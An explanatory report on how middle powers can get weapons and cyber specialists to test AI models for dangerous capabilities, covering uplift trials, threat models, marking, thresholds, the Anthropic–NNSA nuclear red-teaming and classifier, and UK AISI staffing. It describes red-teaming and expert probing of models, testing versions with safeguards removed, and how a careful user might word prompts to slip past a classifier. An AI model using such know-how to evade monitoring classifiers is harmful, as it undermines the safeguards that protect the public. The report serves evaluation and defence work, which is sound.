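# How smaller states can obtain the weapons and cyber expertise needed to test AI models for dangerous capabilities

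## What weapons and cyber specialists contribute to testing an AI model

A dangerous-capability assessment is a test of whether an AI model could materially help someone cause mass harm, together with a judgement of what the results imply. Most assessments concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons or attacks on computer networks. AI companies run them before releasing a model. Governments began running them after 2023, when Britain founded what is now its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the United States set up its own testing centre, initially called the US AI Safety Institute. Both can call on weapons laboratories, defence scientists and signals agencies (which intercept communications and protect government networks). Most other countries' institutes cannot get this help or have not arranged to.

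Machine-learning engineers can put a thousand questions to a model in an afternoon, but they need weapons and cyber specialists to judge whether an answer would work in practice and whether it would matter if it did.

A trial from the summer of 2025 shows how badly test results can be misread. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 novices spent eight weeks in a real laboratory on tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use AI models and the internet, and half could use only the internet. Similar shares finished the core tasks with AI (5.2%) and without it (6.6%). In one task, assembling pieces of DNA, the trial's records show that 56 of the 60 AI users who ordered materials ordered the right ones, but only 12 succeeded. Poor manual skill seemed the obvious explanation.

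Biologists later reviewed the participants' notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND. They found that many participants had ordered the right pieces along with several wrong ones, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had an approach that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on step may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), whereas the original coding implied 21%. Bad advice from the models caused much of the failure, and the paper reports that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

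### The threat model

An assessment starts with a threat model, which is a written account of who might cause a harm, the steps they would take, and which step an AI model could make easier. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, gives an example. A few people with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 try to make a dangerous pathogen, and most fail because they lack specialised laboratory technique. An engineer could guess the degree and the budget, but the part about technique has to come from someone who has watched people fail at it.

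A harmless, invented example can illustrate the remaining steps. Suppose a food ministry worries that an AI model could help amateurs counterfeit a protected mountain cheese. It hires a master cheesemaker, who splits the job into four stages and estimates an amateur's chances at each with only a search engine: 0.9 for getting the milk and cultures, 0.5 for making the curd, 0.1 for ripening the wheel and 0.4 for getting it past a wholesaler. Multiplying these gives a 1.8% chance of success. A model that raised the curd stage to 0.9 would increase the total only to 3.2%, while one that raised ripening to 0.5 would increase it to 9%. The ministry should therefore test mostly for help with ripening, which its software team would not have known without the cheesemaker.

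*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arithmetic for biological weapons. The chance of success is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ, where each p is the attacker's chance of clearing a stage after clearing all the earlier ones. If a physical stage is very hard, even a lot of written help with other stages changes the total little. Some stages have several alternative routes, and the chance of getting through such a stage is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, which is higher than the chance for any single route. If the cheese forger can also try selling online, with a 0.5 chance of success, the chance of clearing the last stage rises from 0.4 to 0.7 and the total from 1.8% to about 3.2%. Testers need specialists to identify these routes, because missing one means underrating the threat.

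### Questions, tasks and baselines

Specialists next write the test questions or tasks. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe how UK AISI does this. A question should be relevant to the threat model, sound like the person who would ask it, and be hard to answer with a quick search. They often saw writers drift into "exam-like" questions that no real user would type. Specialists also write the marking guidance, including what earns partial credit, and the institute usually goes through two or three rounds of trial answers before settling on a final version. Our cheesemaker drafts 50 questions, cuts ten that any handbook answers, and rewrites the remaining 40 as a worried amateur might ask them (the rind has cracked and smells of ammonia, what now?).

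Test questions written by experts become less useful as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, while recent gains are concentrated in hard tasks thought to bear on real-world risk. A government that pays experts once for a question set will need them again within a model generation or two.

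A model's score means little without a baseline to compare it with. The baseline is often how well people do on the same questions, which depends on who they are and how they are paid. Experts with ample time and web access come close to the best that humans can do, while novices in a hurry resemble ordinary users. In the cheese test, twelve professionals average 45% and twelve amateurs with internet access average 20%. UK AISI tried paying a flat fee per answer with a bonus for correct ones, and Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen report that some participants typed a short wrong answer and moved on when a question looked too hard.

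Expert baselines can be surprisingly low. UK AISI's are 48% for chemistry and 38% for biology, and by December 2025 the best models it had tested were beating its expert baseline by up to 60%. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests models on multi-step biology tasks that also need software skills, also found that leading models match or exceed human experts. Now that models commonly beat experts, a government can't tell much from that result about which model to worry about. It needs specialists to say what further evidence would help it decide.

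That evidence is usually uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with other available means. Uplift depends heavily on the task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with the internet alone. In the laboratory trial, by contrast, AI made no significant difference to who finished. Both results can be right, since the first study measured answers to problems and the trial measured practical work with cells and DNA.

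A test's result also depends on what counts as "other available means". When the AI developer Reflection tested its Beam model, it gave the comparison group a rival model, Kimi K3, to find out what Beam's release would add. Experts marked participants' written plans against 14 indicators. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 9 of 10 Beam users and 8 of 10 Kimi users scored zero. Reflection says the difference is not statistically significant and that nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

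### Running the model and marking its answers

Engineers know best how to run the model. Because its answers vary, UK AISI typically collects five per question and averages the marks. But a model may do far better when someone who knows the subject steers it. UK AISI has more than 80 automated cyber tests and finds that such tests often miss the upper end of a model's abilities. Its *Our Research Agenda* describes "expert probing", in which joint teams of cyber and AI specialists push a model as a skilled attacker would and record how little human help it needs. This is a form of red-teaming, in which experts act as adversaries to find out what a model can be made to do. In the cheese case, the model answers each of 40 questions five times, and the 200 answers score 44%. The score rises to 60% after the engineers give the model photographs of the rind and a log of cellar temperatures, as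 the cheesemaker suggested.

Someone then has to mark the 200 answers. Experts are slow and expensive, so testers usually have a second AI model mark the answers against the experts' guidance, and have the experts check its marking. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen say the institute typically collects expert marks on 50 answers from each new system for this check.

It is worth having specialists check automatic marking. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink asked models for a plan to engineer a petunia that resists a pesticide without spreading the change through its pollen. The automatic marker judged 86% of one model's plans feasible. Human experts then reviewed a small sample of passing plans from all the models and downgraded more than 70% of the sample. A common fault was proposing a generic carrier for the new gene when the marking scheme required a named one. However, Pencharz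 and colleagues were not sure that naming the carrier much affected whether the plan would work. If it didn't, the scheme was too strict and the automatic marker had been roughly right, but only a plant geneticist could settle whether that was the case.

Automatic marking is improving. Researchers at RAND found that their best automatic marker did as well as a small pilot group of human markers, who were not experts.

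The cheesemaker marks 50 answers again and gives the same mark as the automated marker on 41. In seven of the nine disagreements, the answer gives the right cellar temperature but doesn't say that the wheels of cheese will rot unless they are turned. The engineers tighten the marking guidance and run the automated marker again, and the model's score drops from 60% to 52%.

### The threshold and the judgement

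A threshold is the result at which testers draw a conclusion or act, and they should set it before the test. McCaslin and colleagues distinguish results that "rule out" a dangerous ability from results that "rule in" one. An easy test can rule an ability out without being able to rule it in, because a model that fails simple questions is probably no use to an attacker, but one that passes them may be no use either. The cheese ministry had agreed that a score below the amateurs' 20% would end the matter and a score above the professionals' 45% would lead to a trial with people. The model scored 52%, so the ministry held the trial. Six of the 30 amateurs with the model made a wheel that fooled a wholesaler, compared with three of the 30 with the internet alone. Even if the model made no difference, chance would produce a lead at least that large about one time in four.

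The largest study of this kind that covers all the CBRN domains shows how much the result depends on the threshold. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote attack plans, some with an unreleased model and some with only a search engine, and 67 specialists marked them without knowing which were which. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the marking scale, both for plans written from scratch and for plans revised with the model's help. Only the improvement in radiological plans met this threshold. A second threshold was whether the model gave instructions as good as an expert teacher's in at least 10% of cases. All four domains met it, with figures from 19% for biology to 69% for chemistry. The developers then added safeguards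 and tested again, and the model no longer crossed the thresholds.

Companies do not agree on where to set these thresholds. Anterola and colleagues compared the policies of three leading developers as they stood in April 2026. OpenAI's cyber threshold depended on what a model can do, Google DeepMind's depended on the extra harm expected from it, and Anthropic had no cyber threshold. For biology, they concluded that the evidence is too thin to support any numerical threshold. Because industry has no agreed number to copy, a government institute needs people who can defend one.

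Finally, specialists judge whether a real attacker would get this far and whether anyone would choose this method. Gupta and colleagues asked a separate panel, which included people with ten or more years in the military, intelligence or police work, how likely the authorities were to stop each plot. In *Revolution or Evolution?*, a study funded by the US Defense Department, Bajema and Zarka (2025) report that the experts they interviewed commonly complained that risk analysts credit attackers with too much inventiveness, when most stick to methods they know. In the cheese case, a fraud inspector points out that each wheel occupies a cellar for ten months and earns less than honest work would. The ministry lets the model go on sale and decides to test its successor on ripening.

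Specialists may have to do all this quickly. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later and submitted its final report on 13 November. The model went on public sale on 17 November. That is too little time to recruit a virologist, let alone get one a security clearance.

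### What is public and what is secret

Specialists are harder to find in some domains than in others, because some knowledge is in any university library and some is classified, which means a state restricts it by law to people with a clearance and a need to know.

| Domain | Openly published | Controlled by law | Secret | In short supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Most of the science, including many laboratory methods | Holding and exporting dangerous agents | Past weapons programmes, current threat intelligence | Hands-on skill |
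| Chemistry | Most general and industrial chemistry | Listed warfare agents and the chemicals used to make them | Details of weaponisation | People who have handled warfare agents |
| Nuclear | Basic physics and reactor engineering | Fissile material, related equipment and know-how | Weapon design | Anyone who may lawfully judge a design |
| Cyber | Many known flaws, tools and training exercises | Unauthorised access, some exports of intrusion tools | Agencies' own methods, undisclosed flaws, intelligence on adversaries | Staff with operational experience |

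Biology is the most open of the four fields. Bajema and Zarka contrast its start-ups, universities and commercial suppliers with nuclear work, which is more tightly regulated and far less commercial. Skill is harder to find than knowledge, and a pilot study by Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, starts from the premise that it is often the bigger barrier for an untrained person. A country with good hospitals and universities can staff most of a biological assessment without using secret data. How much such data would add is disputed, and those who think it unnecessary can cite the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory questions that outside specialists wrote.

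Many industrial chemists could grade a model's answers on chemical synthesis, but few people anywhere have lawfully worked with nerve agents, and most of them work for governments.

In the nuclear domain, the specialist's knowledge is itself secret. US law treats nuclear weapons information as Restricted Data from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. The Amazon study suggests what specialists can still test without access to that information. Its nuclear scenario concerned a smuggler with $75,000 moving material across a border, and its specialists never had to say whether a weapon design would work. Testing whether a design would work takes a weapons laboratory, which is why Anthropic went to the US government for its nuclear tests.

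Cyber has the largest private workforce, and its results are easier to score because an attack on a practice system either gets in or does not. Testers use a cyber range, a closed practice network on which attacks can be tried and scored. On one range with 32 steps, GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts (cited in Anterola et al.). A private security firm could build and run a similar range, but it would struggle to say how closely the range resembles a defended power grid or which hostile group would gain most from the model. Governments turn to their signals agencies for those judgments. Secrecy therefore hinders a cyber assessment mainly at the start, when testers write the threat model, and at the end, when they judge the result, whereas it hinders nuclear work at every step.

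### Who holds the knowledge

Five kinds of body employ these people:

- defence laboratories, which study chemical and biological agents in order to protect troops
- nuclear laboratories
- public-health laboratories, which handle dangerous pathogens in order to diagnose them
- signals agencies
- private firms and research groups, from network-security companies to SecureBio.

The labels can be misleading. For example, the biology pilot just mentioned took place at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, and its subjects were staff who had never done wet-lab work.

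Agencies with weapons and cyber expertise rarely answer to the ministry that runs the AI institute. UK AISI names the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre among its partners, and declines to publish details of its work on dual-use science. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on openly released models, proposes that other governments also pair their AI institutes with security agencies, so that classified data and operational experience shape the tests.

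The states with most reason to consider this are the middle powers, which here means countries other than the United States and China that have real technical and diplomatic weight and that build or sponsor AI models. Canada and France have the developers Cohere and Mistral, respectively. South Korea's government has funded a contest among domestic developers since 2025, and Japan's government subsidises computing for its domestic developers. Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre in Switzerland released an open model, Apertus, in 2025, and a government research institute in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates, publishes the Falcon models. Of these six countries, only Canada belongs to the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing partnership with the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, and only France has nuclear weapons. The other five joined the Non-Proliferation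 Treaty as states without nuclear weapons, so they have promised not to build any and have no stock of weapon designers, but all six countries have universities, hospitals and network-security staff.

A smaller state has four options. It can use domestic expertise, if its defence laboratory or signals agency will lend people to a civilian institute. It can hire private specialists, but only for what they know and are free to sell. It can rely on another state's findings, which costs least but means trusting a judgement whose evidence it may never see. Or it can share test material, models or staff with other states, under safeguards that protect the secret parts, if the providing state's laws allow it.

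## Nuclear weapons: testing Claude with the US weapons laboratories

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, tests them for biological risk itself, with help from outside specialists such as biosecurity staff at the consultancy Deloitte. But in its May 2025 system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said it ran no nuclear or radiological tests of its own and relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear stockpile. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the think tank CSIS, lists the NNSA's three weapons laboratories as Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia.

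Anthropic is a rich company in a country with thousands of nuclear warheads, and it still had to get its nuclear expertise from the US weapons laboratories. South Korea and Switzerland have no nuclear weapons, so a developer in Seoul or Zurich would have to get that expertise from a foreign government.

### A year of tests in a top-secret cloud

The system card dates the formal partnership to February 2024, while Anthropic elsewhere says the evaluations began in April 2024. The first public account, Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, appeared that November and also gives April. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use, and the NNSA ran it in a top-secret environment. Anthropic believed that no leading AI model had been used in one before. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude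 3.5 Sonnet, looking for ways someone could misuse the model to develop a weapon. The pilot was due to run until February 2025.

Taking the model to the specialists matters because both a good test question about a weapon and the guidance for marking it may contain secrets. In a closed environment, a weapons scientist can type the question, compare the model's answer with the correct one and record a mark without anyone at the company needing to see any of it.

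The drawback is that the company learns very little. The NNSA gave Anthropic "only high-level metrics and guidance", according to the system card. Anthropic told Axios in 2024 that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. But it did not publish the results, so the public still does not know whether any version of Claude alarmed a weapons scientist.

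This much secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Biologists were able to correct the 2025 laboratory trial because they could read the participants' notebooks. If an NNSA tester asked clumsy questions or marked an answer too harshly, only someone with the right clearance could notice. A foreign government relying on the result would have to trust the NNSA's judgement and Anthropic's summary of it.

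### From red-teaming to a classifier

Something more portable came out of the work in August 2025. Anthropic and the NNSA announced a classifier, which is an AI system that sorts text into categories, much as a spam filter sorts email. This one separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about reactors, medicine or policy. Anthropic describes how the two organisations built it:

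1. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude.
2. Drawing on what they had learned, they wrote a list of indicators that distinguish a worrying conversation from a harmless one. They wrote it at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to receive it.
3. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier.
4. Starting from example prompts that the NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some benign, and ran the classifier on them.
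5. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the cycle.

Anthropic could not give its users' conversations to a nuclear weapons agency, and the agency could not share classified material, so they used artificial prompts. Anthropic says that working around these restrictions was harder than the technical work.

An indicator list can be less secret than the knowledge behind it because it describes suspicious behaviour. A customs officer can learn that an order for a certain kind of pump deserves a second look without learning how to build a centrifuge. For the same reason, the list can help a company notice that a user may be seeking a weapon, but it can't help the company judge whether the model's answer would bring the user any closer to one, which is the purpose of a dangerous-capability assessment.

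Anthropic first ran the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic. It flagged some harmless conversations that mentioned nuclear weapons only in connection with current events in the Middle East. An AI system that summarises many flagged conversations together then identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is mildly encouraging, but the red-teamers wrote deliberately alarming prompts, and a careful proliferator would try to sound like a student. Anthropic gave no figures for live traffic.

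### What the test figures imply

The classifier labelled 96.2% of the artificial prompts correctly. It caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) first reported the remaining 5.2% as harmless conversations wrongly flagged, but was later corrected to say that they were harmful ones the classifier had missed.

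Anthropic did not say how many prompts of each kind it used, but its percentages can be used to estimate that roughly 73% were harmful. This calculation is not Anthropic's. There were no false alarms, so every error was a missed harmful prompt. These errors made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts (100% − 96.2%), so the harmful share was about 3.8 ÷ 5.2, or 73%.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts. If there were 300, about 220 were harmful and about 80 were benign, so "no false alarms" means none in about 80 attempts. By the usual 95% standard, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from zero to about 3.7%, because a classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of benign prompts would still flag none of 80 about one time in twenty.

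That range matters because harmful conversations are rare. Suppose a company runs the classifier on a million conversations about nuclear subjects, ten of which are harmful. The classifier should catch nine or ten of them. The table shows how many harmless conversations it would also flag.

| True false-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | about 37,000 | about 1 in 3,900 |
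| 0.1% | about 1,000 | about 1 in 106 |
| 0.01% | about 100 | about 1 in 12 |

At the highest false-alarm rate, the tool would be useless without a second filter, while at the lowest, one analyst could read everything it flagged in a few days. Anthropic's test does not show which rate is closer to the true one. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01% would require testing about 30,000 benign prompts with no false alarms.

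Anthropic's headline figure of 96% is even less informative about real use, because it depends on a test set in which nearly three in four prompts were harmful. In the million conversations above, a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99.999% of the time.

The harmful test prompts were based on the NNSA's examples, and the classifier on its indicators. A high detection rate therefore shows that Anthropic turned the NNSA's list into working software, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous conversations would fall outside that list.

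### The TRAINS taskforce

Anthropic had to make its own arrangement with the NNSA, but the US government has also built a more general route to its specialists through its AI testing centre (renamed CAISI in June 2025 and now called CAISSI). In November 2024 the centre set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it chairs. The taskforce covers nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological security, cyber security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

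The founding members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. The Defense Department's contingent included the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals agency. The Department of Energy (2024) brought in ten national laboratories and listed them by name. All three weapons laboratories are there, along with civilian science laboratories such as Argonne and Brookhaven. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. (NIST is the standards agency that houses the centre.)

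Members lend the taskforce specialists and equipment, develop tests with it, and take part in joint red-teaming and risk assessments. The centre therefore doesn't have to negotiate with a different agency each time its engineers need help understanding a model's answer. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of weapons scientists' time the centre gets. PNNL, one of the ten laboratories, sent a research psychologist who works on AI literacy and the head of its investment in generative AI, neither of whom is a weapon designer (PNNL, 2024).

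To get models to test, the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to earlier ones that it had renegotiated. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. The agreements also allow for testing in classified environments. Several companies now have access, at least on paper, to the kind of testing that Anthropic had arranged with the NNSA.

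The NSA's role has grown too. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) describes an executive order under which developers can volunteer their most advanced models for up to a month of government vetting before release. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reported in August that the NSA has a key role in the programme. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House finalised the programme's rules that month but had not published them by September. Foreign governments that wanted to copy the programme therefore could not consult its rules.

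Even in the United States, access to weapons specialists depends on politics. In early 2026, in a dispute about autonomous weapons and surveillance, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The dispute put at risk the arrangement Anthropic relied on to test Claude for nuclear risks. An NNSA spokesperson said that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

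Some cooperation survived or resumed. In June the Associated Press reported that Anthropic and US agencies had recently worked together to look for vulnerabilities in government systems. By the end of November, Anthropic was advertising its newest models to American public-sector security teams in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026). Both cases concern cyber security, so they do not show what became of the nuclear tests.

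### Restricted Data and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes American nuclear weapons information secret from the moment it exists, a rule lawyers call the "born secret" doctrine. The Act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category. The government has released most of the data on civilian reactors. The rest stays secret even if a private citizen works it out from library books.

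Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* that anyone who communicates Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that somebody will use it to do so, can go to prison. The government can also ask a court to stop a person who is about to communicate it.

The government did so in 1979. The journalist Howard Morland had interviewed scientists and officials and written an article for the magazine *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works, using only material open to the public. The government argued that the danger lay in combining this material, and a judge, with some reluctance, temporarily blocked publication. The government dropped the case later that year after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ever ruled on whether the doctrine is constitutional.

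Language models are also good at putting scattered public facts together. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that produced instructions for a bomb might well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it had learned only from public sources. They add that if someone could extract a design from the internal numbers (weights) of an open model, which anyone can download, the weights themselves might be secret from the moment training put the information there. A company that keeps its weights private can filter the model's outputs, so perhaps only the outputs would count as secret.

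Under this doctrine, a private tester who got a workable design from a model might have Restricted Data on an ordinary laptop. The tester would probably not know it, because only a specialist with a clearance could confirm that the design works, and that confirmation would also be secret. Zhang and Henderson note that informal conversations with the government may work for a few large companies, and they call for a clear process that smaller developers could use.

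The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, adds an international barrier. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Article I forbids them to help any state without nuclear weapons, in any way, to make or acquire them. Under Article II, the other members give up nuclear weapons and promise not to seek or receive help in making them. Article IV protects their right to civil nuclear energy, which is why Canada, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland have many reactor engineers.

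The treaty does not mention testing software, and a test meant to keep people from getting a bomb is not obviously assistance in building one. From 2007, Britain worked with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, on ways to verify the dismantling of a warhead. They developed a detector that would show inspectors only whether an object had passed a check. States with and without nuclear weapons can therefore cooperate on such work if the results reveal little enough.

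Detailed marks, however, could give away weapon design information. If a Japanese institute sent an American weapons laboratory 200 answers that a Japanese model had given about weapon design, and the laboratory marked each one right or wrong, the institute could keep only the correct answers and have a set of design facts checked by experts. Marking that is more useful to the testers also comes closer to the help that Article I forbids.

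A state without nuclear weapons can easily use only one of the four ways to get expertise. It can ask a state that has weapon designers for an overall finding, such as whether a model is safe to release, and accept it without seeing the evidence. It has no designers of its own, and it can't hire them abroad because, unlike retired virologists, former designers are still bound by secrecy. It also can't share test material freely with a state that has designers. These limits apply to all six middle powers considered here except France, which has nuclear weapons.

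### Whether a chatbot could help anyone build a bomb

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, doubts that this effort is worth much. She discussed the classifier in *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* (Gault, 2025). According to the AI Now Institute's summary, she considers Anthropic's promise both "a magic trick and security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude's training data contained no nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

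Sceptics can also point out that a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which text cannot produce. Basic design knowledge was also within reach before chatbots. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a bomb on paper from public sources to show that governments should guard plutonium better. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models how AI might change the risk. In its model, design work speeds up quickly, but materials and physics impose "hard stops".

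The argument about training data is the weaker of the two. Morland and Phillips worked only from public sources, and the US government still thought what they had put together was dangerous. A model that has read the same sources, and many more, might do the same. The 2025 paper adds that models have begun to produce original scientific results, so gaps in their training data may limit them less in future.

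The argument about materials is stronger, but its strength depends on the threat model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a terrorist group has a 0.1% chance of getting enough material and a 30% chance of producing a working design. If AI raised the chance of a working design to 90%, the group's overall chance would triple but remain tiny, going from 0.03% to 0.09%. Suppose instead that a government already runs an enrichment plant and has a 90% chance of making the material. If AI raised its chance of a working design from 60% to 90%, its overall chance would go from 54% to 81%. A government that can enrich uranium usually has good physicists too, so the real gain might be smaller, or might come as time saved.

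This suggests that testers should worry less about lone amateurs and more about states, or groups that have obtained material. Anthropic's system card similarly distinguishes between people with basic technical training and moderately resourced state programmes. In May 2025 the company believed that its models were far from being able to give such programmes substantial help with CBRN weapons. The proliferation paper also finds that risk rises steeply if governments delay major improvements in detection equipment for more than about three years, which is a reason to fund the search for secret programmes as well as chatbot filters.

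The classifier may have some value even if Khlaaf is right about Claude, because someone who asks for help with a weapon reveals an interest in one, however poor the answer. The NNSA's results could show how much the model itself would help, but they are secret, so outsiders can only argue from general principles.

### Whether a developer abroad could use the list

Anthropic said in August 2025 that it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It hoped that any AI developer could use the partnership as a blueprint, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. But sharing the approach doesn't mean sharing the list, and Anthropic said that developers would build similar safeguards "in partnership with NNSA". Google can contact the NNSA directly, but a Swiss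 university would first need the US government to agree to help, and export controls might apply to whatever the NNSA sent.

The announcement and the press reports from that month don't mention any other developer, American or foreign, that had received the list. They were published too early to show whether anyone adopted it later.

If a developer abroad got the list, how it could use it would depend on how it releases its models. Cohere and Mistral run models for customers on computers they control, so they could check those conversations as Anthropic does. The makers of Apertus and Falcon publish their models' weights, so anyone who downloads a model can run it without the classifier. These developers could use the list to remove worrying documents from the training data before release, but that is a different task and would need its own test. A Korean or Japanese developer would also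 have to check that the classifier worked in its users' language.

A state without nuclear weapons could also write its own list. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, publishes long lists of sensitive equipment and materials. Canada, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland are members, and their customs and licensing officers already look for buyers who give implausible explanations. Former inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that civil nuclear programmes are not diverted to weapons, know the outward signs of a hidden weapons programme. A list from these people would probably miss signs that only a weapon designer would recognise.

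Smaller states would do better at testing for false alarms. An engineer, a doctor or a historian doesn't need a security clearance to judge that a question about reactor fuel, cancer treatment or the Cuban missile crisis is harmless. Without US help or permission, a country with a civil nuclear industry could assemble the 30,000 benign prompts that Anthropic's published test lacked.

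## Britain: building a testing institute around defence and intelligence staff

The British government brought weapons and intelligence specialists into its testing institute, UK AISI, to work beside the machine-learning engineers, whereas Anthropic had to take its model to the weapons scientists. UK AISI belongs to a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Star, describes the institute's staff as a mix of weapons inspectors, public-health researchers and code breakers. Others come from universities and technology companies.

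### Hiring and pay

The UK government launched a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 and turned it into the institute that November. According to UK AISI's progress reports, 23 researchers joined between October 2023 and early February 2024, and the technical team passed 30 by May. The institute was testing models before release by February, and in May it published its first results on cyber, chemical and biological abilities. Another state might therefore hope for first results within about six months, if it already has a similar taskforce and companies are willing to hand over models. A full set of tests takes longer. In a review of its first year, UK AISI reported spending thousands of hours on its test suites.

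The institute now has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to UK AISI. The Star reports total government backing of £360 million, enough for about five and a half years at that rate. The newspaper puts the American centre's 2026 budget at only about $10 million, which excludes the specialists and equipment that other US agencies lend through the TRAINS taskforce.

Salaries probably make up less than half of UK AISI's budget. Its *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, a job advertisement that closed in September 2026, offers between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. If 100 technical staff all earned the maximum, their pay and pensions would cost just under £17 million, or about a quarter of the annual budget. Senior leaders can earn more, and the institute also employs policy and operations staff. At that rate, a team of ten chemical and biological specialists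 would cost at most £1.7 million a year, which any of the six middle powers could afford.

At the top level, the institute pays a base salary of £74,605 and a "technical allowance" of £70,395, and it makes pension contributions only on the base. The post is outside the civil service's pay framework for digital and data staff. The institute can therefore nearly double a specialist's pay without promoting them to a higher grade, which would be harder to justify to colleagues who remain on the old grade.

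Even the doubled salary is far below what AI companies pay. The Star reports that many staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars, and that some call their time at the institute a "tour of duty". A weapons inspector or a bacteriologist is unlikely to have had such an offer, so the allowance may matter more to these specialists than to the engineers.

### Vetting and partner agencies

The biology post requires two security clearances, which the institute sponsors, so applicants don't need either in advance. For Security Check, applicants should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years, and for Developed Vetting, typically around ten. The advertisement makes appointment conditional on Security Check and continued employment conditional on both, so a recruit can apparently start work before Developed Vetting is finished.

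The residency rules make it hard to fill a gap in expertise from abroad. A country with no one who has handled nerve agents could recruit a retired foreign specialist and still be unable to show that person anything secret for years. UK AISI seems to avoid this problem by varying the rules. Under its standard terms, recruits need a basic check and the institute may be able to hire people of any nationality. The head of its red team is a 25-year-old American who studied at Harvard. The application form also includes an unexplained question about whether candidates are citizens of a Five Eyes country.

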